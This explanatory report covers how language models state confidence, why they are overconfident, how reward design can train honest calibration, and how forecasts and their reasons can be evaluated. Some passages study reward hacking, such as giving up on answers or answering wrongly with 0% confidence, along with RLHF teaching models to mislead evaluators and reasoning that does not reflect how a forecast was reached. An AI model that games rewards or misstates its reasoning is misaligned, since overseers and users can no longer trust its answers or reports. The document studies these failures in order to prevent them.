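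Asking the model for its confidence is easy and works with any chatbot. The result, called verbalized confidence, is what users see. But the model generates the figure like any other text, so it may not match the other two measures, and it can change from one request to the next. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that when Claude rated its confidence repeatedly on the same questions, the typical spread was 2 percentage points on one test and 13 on another.

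It also matters when the model is asked for its confidence. As *CALIBER* (2026) explains, confidence stated before the model starts work can depend only on the question, while confidence stated afterwards can also depend on the reasoning and the answer. Confidence stated beforehand can still be informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its chance for each. It then attempted the 87 that passed an audit. The estimates separated the conjectures it settled from the others fairly well, with an AUC of 0.714 (guessing gives 0.5).

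### What the early studies found

GPT-3 needed training to state useful confidence levels. Lin and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions with its own answers, each labeled with how often it got that type of question right, then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better). Its token probabilities scored 0.37, and stating the same figure every time scored 0.34. But on multiplication and division, its stated confidence did no better than stating the same figure every time, and token probabilities did best.

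Later models could do this without special training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared stated confidence with agreement among ten answers. It measured *calibration error* by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The table shows the results for GPT-4, and lower error is better.

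| Questions | Agreement among ten answers | Stated confidence | Stated confidence, after giving four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| School science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Asking the model for four possible answers with a probability for each helped on the two harder sets, perhaps because it made the model consider alternatives. All three methods did worst on questions about common misconceptions, where a model is likely to repeat the same wrong answer.

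Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the same year. The five models they tested mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but were right much less often. Better prompts reduced calibration error, but stated confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were right. The two studies are compatible, since stated confidence can be better calibrated than the alternative and still be too high. Newer models have replaced all the ones in these studies.

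### Do reasoning models state their confidence more accurately?

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six of them with similar models that don't, on six sets of 1,000 questions. The reasoning models had better calibration in 33 of the 36 comparisons. (The paper gives two different models, QwQ and Qwen3, identical scores throughout its main tables, which looks like a copying error, so the exact count may be off.)

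On trivia questions, one reasoning model stated better-calibrated probabilities than an ordinary model built on the same base, although it answered hardly any more questions correctly. Its calibration error was 4 percentage points, compared with 13 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model chose one of its top two confidence levels, 85% or 95%, more than 80% of the time, while the reasoning model used a wider range. In one example, a reasoning model's confidence in the answer "Cleisthenes" fell when Pericles came up in its reasoning as an alternative and rose again when he was ruled out. Removing this kind of exploration from the reasoning made calibration worse.

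The improvement has limits. The same reasoning model rarely stated a confidence below 55%. On graduate-level questions outside mathematics, its AUC was 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) defines a reply as *faithful* if each claim sounds as confident as the model internally is. This is different from calibration, because a model that is internally 95% confident in a wrong answer and says so is faithful but still misleads the user.

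Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, rated how sure each step of a model's reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared these ratings with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. The correlation depended on the estimate. It was 0.63 for one based on token probabilities, but only 0.10 for one based on agreement among repeated attempts. So a model may not have a single internal confidence that its words could match.

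How sure the models' wording sounded also changed little with difficulty. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 63% of mathematics competition problems right and 6% of a set of very hard expert questions, but the average sureness of its wording fell only from 0.83 to 0.68.

Training on long examples of reasoning made models sound more hesitant without making them much less confident internally. On graduate-level questions, the sureness of one small model's replies fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while one estimate of its internal confidence rose from 0.91 to 0.93 and another fell from 0.91 to 0.82. Gani and colleagues rightly count this as a loss of faithfulness, but the hesitation might still help users. Two stronger reasoning models got fewer than half of these questions right, so replies from the small model that sounded 96% sure were probably much too confident.

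### Why stated confidence clusters near the top

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 87% of 15,000 answers came with a confidence of at least 90 out of 100. The figures changed when the researchers asked for confidence in a different format. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that six of seven small models stated a confidence of at least 95% in more than 87% of their answers.

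These models stated high probabilities but weren't right often enough to justify them. They seem to have useful information about their own reliability that their stated probabilities don't reflect. The study of small models found signs of this information in their internal workings, and *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that training could improve how a model converts such a signal into a stated probability.

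Models may do this because they imitate people, who also tend to state confidence in round, high numbers. Training on people's ratings may also contribute, since people prefer replies that sound certain. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows why the habit can survive training that penalizes overconfidence. In such training, a model tries out answers and confidence levels and learns from the scores they receive. The three models examined in the paper stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. A model that almost never states 30% confidence gets almost no chance to learn when 30% would have been right.

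After such training, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

### How current models differ

Some recent models are still clearly overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. In the harder condition, where the evidence was buried, it gave a figure below 90% for only 5 of 123 answers. Four of those five were wrong, so a low figure was a good warning, but 22 other wrong answers had no such warning. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident in the harder one.

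Other models are underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which used a small set of multiple-choice questions, found this for Claude Opus 4.6 on all four types of question. Claude still had the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, which is well above the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. A user who learns to subtract 15 points from one model's confidence would therefore be wrong to do the same with an underconfident one.

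Models also differ in how often they guess when they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this on factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer or answers only partially. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort is 4%. In September 2026, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

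A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate would then be roughly 57%, because it gave wrong answers to 12 of the 21 percent of questions it didn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, so a low rate doesn't show that a model knows much.

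Nor does the rate measure calibration, because it ignores how confident the model says it is. Here are two invented models that each face 100 questions:

- The first answers 60 questions with 95% confidence and gets 57 right. It answers the other 40 with 25% confidence and gets 10 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but it never declines to answer, so its hallucination rate is 100%.
- The second answers 20 questions with 100% confidence, gets 17 right and declines the other 80. It is overconfident by 15 points, but its hallucination rate is only 3/83, or about 4%.

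A user who can check answers might prefer the first model, whose guesses come with a clear warning.

The term "hallucination rate" can also refer to different measures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed. The 4.2% can't be compared with the 51% from Artificial Analysis.

### Forecasts of events

A model that is well calibrated about facts may not be well calibrated about the future. It may have learned which facts it tends to get right, but a forecast also has to allow for events nobody can know yet.

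Older results on forecasts were poor. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and four language models answered trivia questions, identified drawings, and predicted American football results and Academy Award winners. Both groups overestimated how well they would do. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates of their scores, but the models tended to become even more overconfident. In the drawing task, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14.

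*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel that used 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. Leading models were consistently overconfident, and most would have done better by stating the base rate every time. In older results collected by *Foresight Arena* (2026), the best model on its own had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.136. The general public scored 0.121 and superforecasters 0.096. Larger models and special training have since narrowed the gap with superforecasters.

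A better Brier score doesn't guarantee that users can take a model's probabilities at face value. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a forecaster can get a good Brier score by separating likely from unlikely events well, even if its probabilities are too extreme, and therefore reports calibration error separately.

Suppose an advisor gives a 99% chance of on-time delivery to orders that arrive on time 90% of the time. Its average Brier score on them is 0.098, barely worse than the 0.090 it would get by giving 90%. But the chance of a late delivery is 10%, not 1%. If a late delivery costs the buyer $10,000 and a reserve batch costs $500, the buyer should get the reserve, because the expected loss without it is $1,000. A buyer who believes the advisor would calculate an expected loss of only $100 and skip the reserve.

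### When good averages hide bad advice

Even a perfectly calibrated advisor can be wrong for a particular user. Suppose two advisors forecast the same 200 orders.

| Orders | Arrived on time | Advisor P says | Advisor Q says |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 domestic | 90 | 70% | 90% |
| 100 cross-border | 50 | 70% | 50% |

Advisor P is perfectly calibrated overall, because 140 of the 200 orders arrived on time. But a buyer who orders only from abroad hears 70% when the real chance is 50%. Because 70% is above the buyer's 60% cut-off, the buyer always skips the $4,000 reserve batch and loses an average of $5,000 per order instead of $4,000. P's figure is too low for domestic orders, which cancels out the error in the average but doesn't help this buyer.

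Advisor P only states the base rate for all orders, so a buyer learns something new from it only once. Advisor Q would save buyers $100,000 over the 100 cross-border orders. Both would pass an overall calibration test, so researchers also need to check calibration separately for different topics and users.

In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. How the models expressed uncertainty depended heavily on the subject and the conversation. Confident wording sometimes accompanied right answers and sometimes wrong ones.

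How far a model's stated confidence can be trusted also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave three models about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and had them say in words how sure they were. When GPT-4o, the best of the three, sounded certain, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Part of the gap probably reflects ability, since it got 81% of the questions right in English and 76% in Mandarin. But it also sounded certain in 80% of its Mandarin answers, compared with 42% of its English ones.

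In Japanese, by contrast, most of GPT-4o's answers contained phrases such as "I think". This matches how Japanese speakers usually write, so the phrases may be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Bilingual readers seemed to treat them that way, and were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation.

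## How could a model be trained to give advice in a chosen format?

Developers can change how a model replies by *fine-tuning* it on example replies, which it learns to imitate. They can also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more common. Either method can teach a model to state percentages. Teaching it to state them honestly is harder and depends on how the developer scores them.

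### Why squared error rewards honesty

Suppose a model's answer has a chance p of being right, and the model states a confidence of c. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A natural reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better:

reward = −(c − y)²

The model gets −(1 − c)² with probability p and −c² with probability 1 − p. On average, that comes to:

expected reward = −p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

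Only the first term depends on the stated confidence c, and it is highest when c = p. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores −0.24 on average if its stated confidence is 60%, and −0.33 if it is 90%.

The distance between c and y has to be squared. If the reward were just minus the distance, the same model would average −0.48 by outputting 60% and −0.40 by outputting 100%, so training would make it overstate its confidence.

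Squared error has a serious flaw as the only reward, though, because a model could raise its reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence in it. That gets a reward of 0, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reported honestly, gets −0.24 on average. Adding 1 to the reward for a right answer fixes this. If a model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is 0.36 for a 60% chance, 0.49 for 70% and still 0 for an answer that is sure to be wrong. The model therefore gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

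This flaw only affects a model's confidence in its own answers, since the model can make those answers wrong. Squared error alone is enough for event forecasts, because a bad forecast can't make the factory buyer's parts arrive late.

### Does the combined reward work?

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved that the combined reward favors both accuracy and honesty, then tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained the model on 20,000 questions that require facts from two passages, and removed one or both passages from many questions so that the model often had to guess. The table also shows average results on six other tests, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error is in percentage points, and lower is better.

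| Reward in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The combined reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training. On the other tests, rewarding correctness alone left the model worse calibrated than it was without training, while the combined reward roughly halved the error. But the remaining error of 21 points is still large, and on unfamiliar questions the model's confidence levels for conflicting answers sometimes added up to more than 100%.

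The model also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating its confidence, but most of the improvement came from the combined reward. When the researchers asked the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis, its calibration error fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 9 points without the analysis.

### Rewards that a model can exploit

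Adding a reward for correctness doesn't help if the squared error counts for too much. If the error counts twice as much as correctness, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%. An answer with a 40% chance of being right earns −0.08 on average, so the model does better by giving up on the question and stating 0% confidence, which earns 0.

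Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking". A reward prevents it only if an honest model's expected reward never falls as its chance of being right rises. A squared-error penalty meets this condition if it is weighted no more than the reward for correctness. A common alternative, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome, does not meet it at the same weight, because giving up earns more expected reward than trying whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

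The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on questions like those Damani and colleagues used. The table shows its accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and squared error | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and double squared error | 53% | 23% | 10% |

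With double weight on squared error, the model lost about half its right answers to hard questions but only a sixth of those to easy ones. The theory predicts this, since hard questions more often fall below the 50% threshold. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward cut accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but made little difference on two other sets of questions, so a developer who tested on only one set could easily miss the problem.

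Tan and colleagues also show that a safe reward is essentially a mix of quizzes in which the model may decline to answer, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. In the delivery example, each quiz corresponds to the decision of a buyer with a different cut-off.

Suppose many buyers read the answer "yes, on time" with a stated confidence. A late delivery would cost each of them $10,000, and the prices of their reserve batches are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. Each buyer skips the reserve if the stated confidence implies that skipping is cheaper on average. At a stated confidence of 70%, skipping saves the buyers $4,550 each, averaged over all of them, if the parts arrive on time, and costs them an average of $2,450 each if the parts are late. In units of $5,000, these amounts are 0.91 and −0.49, which equal the combined reward in the two cases. The match holds for any percentage,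 so training on this reward also teaches the model to save these buyers as much as possible on average, even though their cut-offs differ.

### Teaching a model to use the whole scale

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns only from the confidence figure it writes. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores every figure the model might have written. Before writing a confidence figure, the model assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. The paper's *tokenized Brier score* is the average of the squared errors for these numbers, weighted by the model's probabilities.

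For example, suppose an answer is wrong, and the model had a 70% chance of writing "90" and a 30% chance of writing "20". The score is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.58, where lower is better, and training reduces it by making "20" more likely. When an answer is right, training makes "90" more likely instead. Li and colleagues prove that the average score is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right.

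Three models were trained on questions that require several facts, then tested on similar questions and four other question sets. The table shows calibration error in percentage points before and after training.

| Model | Similar questions | Average of four other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 → 4 | 23 → 13 |
| Ministral 8B | 68 → 10 | 38 → 21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63 → 42 | 31 → 25 |

All three improved, but Qwen's confidence remained far from its accuracy even on the kind of question used in training.

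Wang and colleagues explain that a model that almost never states low confidence has little chance to learn when to do so. Their method, CalibSFT, addresses this by fine-tuning the model on a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. The model first answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of two numbers: the share of the 50 answers that were right, and 1 if this answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. If 20 of the 50 were right, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. Across all 50 answers, these targets average 40%, which matches the model's success rate.

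The researchers then choose equal numbers of examples for each target confidence, because 61% of the original targets were exactly 0% or 100%. The model learns the target confidence for both right and wrong answers, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only in right answers.

With the combined reward alone, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 14.5 points on mathematics and 31.2 on general questions. Running CalibSFT first reduced the errors to 8.6 and 18.2 points and raised accuracy slightly. Fine-tuning without the reinforcement learning stage was less successful. It improved calibration on general questions but made the model's confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, lowering the AUC from 0.66 to 0.61.

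Developers can get some of these benefits without training. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had models play a 50-question game with a proper scoring rule, in which a right answer with 90% confidence earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. It then put the record of the game in the prompt before each new question and told the model to think step by step. Across four models and three tests, average calibration error fell from 31 to 13 points. Step-by-step thinking accounted for most of the gain, since it alone lowered the error to 17, while the game record alone lowered it only to 28. Step-by-step thinking also raised accuracy from 64% to 78%, and a model that always sounds sure becomes better calibrated just by being right more often.

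### Are words as easy to learn as numbers?

A developer could also train a model to match its wording to its internal confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had models answer each of 5,654 trivia questions ten times. They measured how well each answer agreed with the others, then had another model rewrite it to include a matching phrase, such as "likely" for agreement between 55% and 70%. Finally, they fine-tuned the original models on the rewritten answers.

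The researchers scored faithfulness on a scale where 1 means the wording matches the model's internal confidence perfectly and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when they only asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The trained model did almost as well on two other sets of trivia questions.

A numerical version scored 0.81, and the two versions' scores were just as close on the other sets, which suggests that numbers and words are about equally easy to learn. But the numerical version used a separate, added component to calculate a figure from the model's internal workings, rather than writing a percentage as text. Its score also avoided any errors from converting words back into numbers, which could explain its small lead.

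Wang and colleagues compare the two formats more directly, because their models wrote both. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after CalibSFT and reinforcement learning. A higher AUC is better.

| Confidence format | Calibration error, mathematics | AUC, mathematics | Calibration error, general | AUC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 15.9 | 0.80 | 20.3 | 0.68 |
| Probability from 0.00 to 1.00 | 8.6 | 0.86 | 18.2 | 0.71 |

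Probabilities did better on every measure. That is unsurprising, since a three-word scale can't separate a 70% chance from an 85% chance if both count as "high".

A developer may not need to train a model separately for each format. Li and colleagues trained models on percentages, then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" instead. The models still separated right answers from wrong ones better than models trained with other methods, though slightly less well than when they used percentages.

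Wording can mislead even when it accurately reflects a model's confidence. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model trained by Eikema and colleagues replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". Elsley was the model's best guess, but most readers would take this reply as a reason to rule him out. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, with about a 25% chance of being right" would be much clearer. The training also assigned the word "impossible" to answers with 10% agreement or less, and the model used it in a third of its answers on the main test.

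### Training reasons through a reader

Developers can use a scoring rule to compare a forecast of "70%" with what happened. No scoring rule applies directly to reasons such as "the supplier has the parts in stock and customs checks are slow", but developers can measure how such reasons affect a reader's forecast.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model using trivia questions with known answers. They turned each question into a broader request, such as one for a paragraph on the topic. A reader saw the model's paragraph and gave probabilities for the possible answers to the original question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer, so the reward was −0.22 if that probability was 80% and −1.61 if it was 20%.

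Using people as readers throughout training would have been too slow, so the researchers trained other language models to stand in for them. They first taught Llama 2 7B to express doubt by fine-tuning it on summaries of many of its own paragraphs. The summaries stated how often each claim appeared in those paragraphs. Then they trained it with the reader-based reward. Simulated and human readers of the resulting model's text made better-calibrated forecasts than readers of a similar model trained only to be factual, and were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the benefit extended to science questions and short biographies.

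But the trained model didn't learn to give evidence. In a biography of the racing engineer Rory Byrne, it wrote, "I estimate with 75% confidence that he has worked as a chief designer" for certain teams, but gave no grounds for the estimate. This makes sense because the researchers tested it with readers who were told to ignore what they already knew, and those readers need only a number. Reasons help most when readers know something the advisor doesn't, so a reward for giving reasons should use readers who do.

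Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used a simulated listener who either accepts or rejects an answer. A model wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The researchers removed the answer itself from each reply, so that the listener had to judge mainly by how confident the reply sounded. They then trained models to prefer replies in this order:

1. right answers that the listener accepted, and wrong answers that the listener rejected
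2. right answers that the listener rejected
3. wrong answers that the listener accepted

In a test, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model, and did not reject significantly more right ones. The trained model hedged more when it was unsure, and used more detail and a more authoritative tone when it was right. This made its tone more informative, but the training did not reward it for giving reasons that people could check. If the model is confidently wrong about a new topic, its authoritative tone will make the error more convincing.

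### When training rewards persuasion

Rewarding a model for readers' accuracy is different from rewarding it for their approval. Suppose an answer is wrong, and a clever explanation raises the reader's confidence in it from 30% to 80%. A reward equal to the reader's confidence rises from 0.3 to 0.8, while one based on squared error falls from −0.09 to −0.64.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that, in experiments on question answering and programming, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. RLHF trains models on a reward meant to reflect people's judgments of their replies.

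The researchers also tried rewarding models only for correct answers. The models gave more correct answers, but people's approval barely rose and sometimes fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The reward had not encouraged the models to explain themselves well. A developer who wants useful reasons therefore has to reward them separately, using some measure other than people's approval.

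If a model is rewarded for its readers' accuracy, a false argument can earn a high reward by convincing readers of the right answer. If the parts do arrive on time, an invented email from the supplier would improve the buyer's forecast as much as a real one. The reward therefore needs a separate check that the stated facts are true.

### What developers' written rules say

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The combined reward produces the same order. If "confident" means 90%, "hedged" means 60% and no answer earns 0, the rewards are 0.99, 0.84, 0, −0.36 and −0.81.

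But a ranking isn't enough to make a model honest, because the sizes of the gaps also matter, and a developer has to choose them. For example, replacing the squared error with the plain distance between c and y gives 0.9, 0.6, 0, −0.6 and −0.9. The order is the same, but that reward trains a model to exaggerate.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to sound neither more nor less sure than they are. It also asks them to offer balanced perspectives and to respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. The first request applies equally to "70%" and "probably", so it doesn't favor either numbers or words. The other two favor giving reasons, but not necessarily withholding a conclusion. A buyer who sees a base rate and its adjustments can still reason independently, and has more information to work with than one who sees only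 the conclusion.

### A possible training recipe

Developers could combine these methods to teach a model when to use each format. The studies above tested some parts of the recipe proposed below separately, but none tested the whole recipe.

1. **Write a rule for choosing the format, with the reason for each part.** For example, the model might give an event probability with a base rate and adjustments when someone must act on an uncertain event. When an answer can be checked, it might show the steps needed to check it. It should follow a user's request for a particular format, and decline to give a number when it has no sound basis for one.
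2. **Fine-tune the model on example replies.** These should include similar questions that need different formats. "What delivery date does the contract set?" calls for the date and the relevant clause, while "Will the parts arrive by then?" calls for a probability.
3. **Reward accurate numbers.** Use squared error for event probabilities, and the combined reward for answer confidence.
4. **Reward reasons that improve readers' forecasts.** Give each simulated reader a relevant fact that the model lacks, such as news that the supplier has sold its stock.
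5. **Penalize reasons that don't match the number.** Show the reasons without the final number to another simulated reader, and compare that reader's estimate with the model's.

In the third step, if replies without a number get a reward of 0, the model can avoid penalties by never giving one, because a reward equal to the negative squared error is never above 0. To prevent this, the developer should ask the model for a probability after every reply, including replies that don't show one to the user, and score that probability.

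The penalty in the last step could also make the number less accurate. Suppose the right probability is 70%, but a reader who sees the model's reasons estimates 90%. If the squared gap between the model's number and the reader's estimate counts as much as the squared error of the forecast, the model gets the best expected reward by giving 80%. It should correct the reasons instead, but changing the number may be easier. To avoid this, the developer could train the number only on the outcome and use the penalty to train only the reasons.

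Even if the number and the reasons agree, the model may have generated the reasons to fit the number. The developer could test for this by changing a fact in the prompt and asking again. If the model's adjustments imply an 86% chance without a port strike, its forecast should move to about 86% when the developer edits the prompt so that the strike is over. Rewarding this consistency would make the adjustments more useful to a buyer who wants to correct them.

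This method would take a lot of compute, because simulated readers must read every reply several times during training. It also needs questions with known outcomes. For forecasts, developers could use events that happened after the model's training data ended, as long as the model can't look up the results.

### Would the training carry over to new situations?

Most of these studies trained models on trivia, mathematics or questions about short passages, but people ask advisors about suppliers, illnesses and job offers, often over a long conversation. The improvements usually carried over to new tests but were smaller there. Damani and colleagues' model, trained with the combined reward, had a calibration error of 3 points on familiar questions and 21 on unfamiliar ones.

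Training a model on the reasons for a rule may help it apply the rule in new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost eliminated the models' own misbehavior on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

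By analogy, a developer who trains a model to write "there is a 70% chance" in reply to thousands of delivery questions might get better results by also including documents that explain why people with different cut-offs need a number, and why someone with private knowledge needs the reasons behind it. This is only a plausible guess, because the experiments were about misbehavior, not the format of advice.

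However, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A model might give careful probabilities when a question about a delivery looks like a forecasting test, then go back to "yes, that should be fine" when a worried buyer mentions the same delivery halfway through a conversation.

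The format may also generalize to more topics than the accuracy does. A model could easily give a percentage on any topic, but whether that percentage is accurate depends on what the model has learned about the topic. If it says "70%" about both trivia and customs delays, it will sound equally precise about each, even if its numbers are reliable only for trivia.

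## How could one check that the format is kept and that it helps?

A developer can test whether a model keeps to a format by asking the same question on its own and in the middle of a long chat, then using a simple program to count the replies that contain a percentage and a base rate. A reply can follow the format and still be a bad forecast, so the developer also needs to check whether the numbers are accurate, whether the reasons are good and fit the numbers, and whether people make better decisions as a result.

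### Are the numbers accurate?

To check calibration, the developer groups past forecasts by stated probability and compares each group's average forecast with the share of events that happened.

Checking whether an advisor's probabilities are accurate takes a lot of forecasts. Suppose an advisor correctly gives each of 100 events a 70% chance. The share that happens will still vary by luck, with a standard error (the typical size of that variation) of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. About one time in 20, the share will be below 61% or above 79%. So 100 forecasts can't reliably distinguish this advisor from one whose 70% forecasts come true 65% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 5-point error, the developer would need roughly 650 forecasts at 70%.

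Even that assumes the events are independent. If the 100 forecasts are for 20 shipments of five orders each, and the orders in a shipment always arrive together, the standard error rises to 10 points.

Luck also inflates calibration error, because gaps between the forecast probability and how often the events happen don't cancel out when they go in opposite directions. On average, a perfectly calibrated advisor would have a gap of nearly 4 percentage points in a group of 100 forecasts at 70%, and about 11 points in a group of ten.

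The average calibration error can also hide much larger errors at high confidence. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested a small language model trained for forecasting. It answered questions about future news events and gave a confidence level with each answer. Its average calibration error was 9 points, but answers with about 75% confidence were right only 44% of the time, and those with about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time. The average was lower because the model was nearly calibrated below 50% confidence.

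Test results also depend on what the prompt contains. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. A developer who tests a model with well-chosen articles will learn little about how it performs for a user who supplies no articles.

### Do the reasons fit the number?

The easiest test is to redo the arithmetic. If the advisor gives a base rate of 80 out of 100 and likelihood ratios of 0.4 and 1.5, its forecast should be 71%. A developer can also guarantee that the forecast matches the stated numbers by using a formula, rather than the model, to calculate it. *LEAP* (2026) describes a system in which a language model interprets each piece of evidence separately and an explicit formula combines its judgments into a forecast.

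The arithmetic can be correct even if the model chose the ratios to fit its figure, so the developer should also change the facts in the prompt, as in the training recipe. Removing a fact the model cited as important should change the forecast, and if the forecast changes, the reasons should too.

Sarfati and colleagues removed a single news article in each of 1,303 tests. In 460 of them, the forecast moved by more than 5 points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the model's written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, so a reader would not have known that the article mattered.

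The researchers also inserted a misleading article into the prompt for each of 489 questions. The model accepted the false evidence and openly cited it on 81% of the questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. Its reasons in these cases were mostly faithful but its judgment was poor, so a faithfulness test can't replace an accuracy test.

A larger version of the model seemed to reach most of its forecasts before it wrote any reasoning. When the researchers made it answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the questions, with almost the same confidence. Its accuracy was only 1.9 points higher when it reasoned first. The model may still have used the evidence it later cited, but its written reasoning wasn't a record of how it reached the answer.

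Removal tests can overstate or understate how much a fact matters. Sarfati and colleagues averaged only three forecasts per prompt, so some of the 5-point shifts may have been due to chance. They also compared reasoning by the overlap in its wording, which could miss a small but important change, such as a different likelihood ratio. If two articles report the same port strike, removing one may change nothing even though the strike matters, so the developer should remove every mention of a fact at once.

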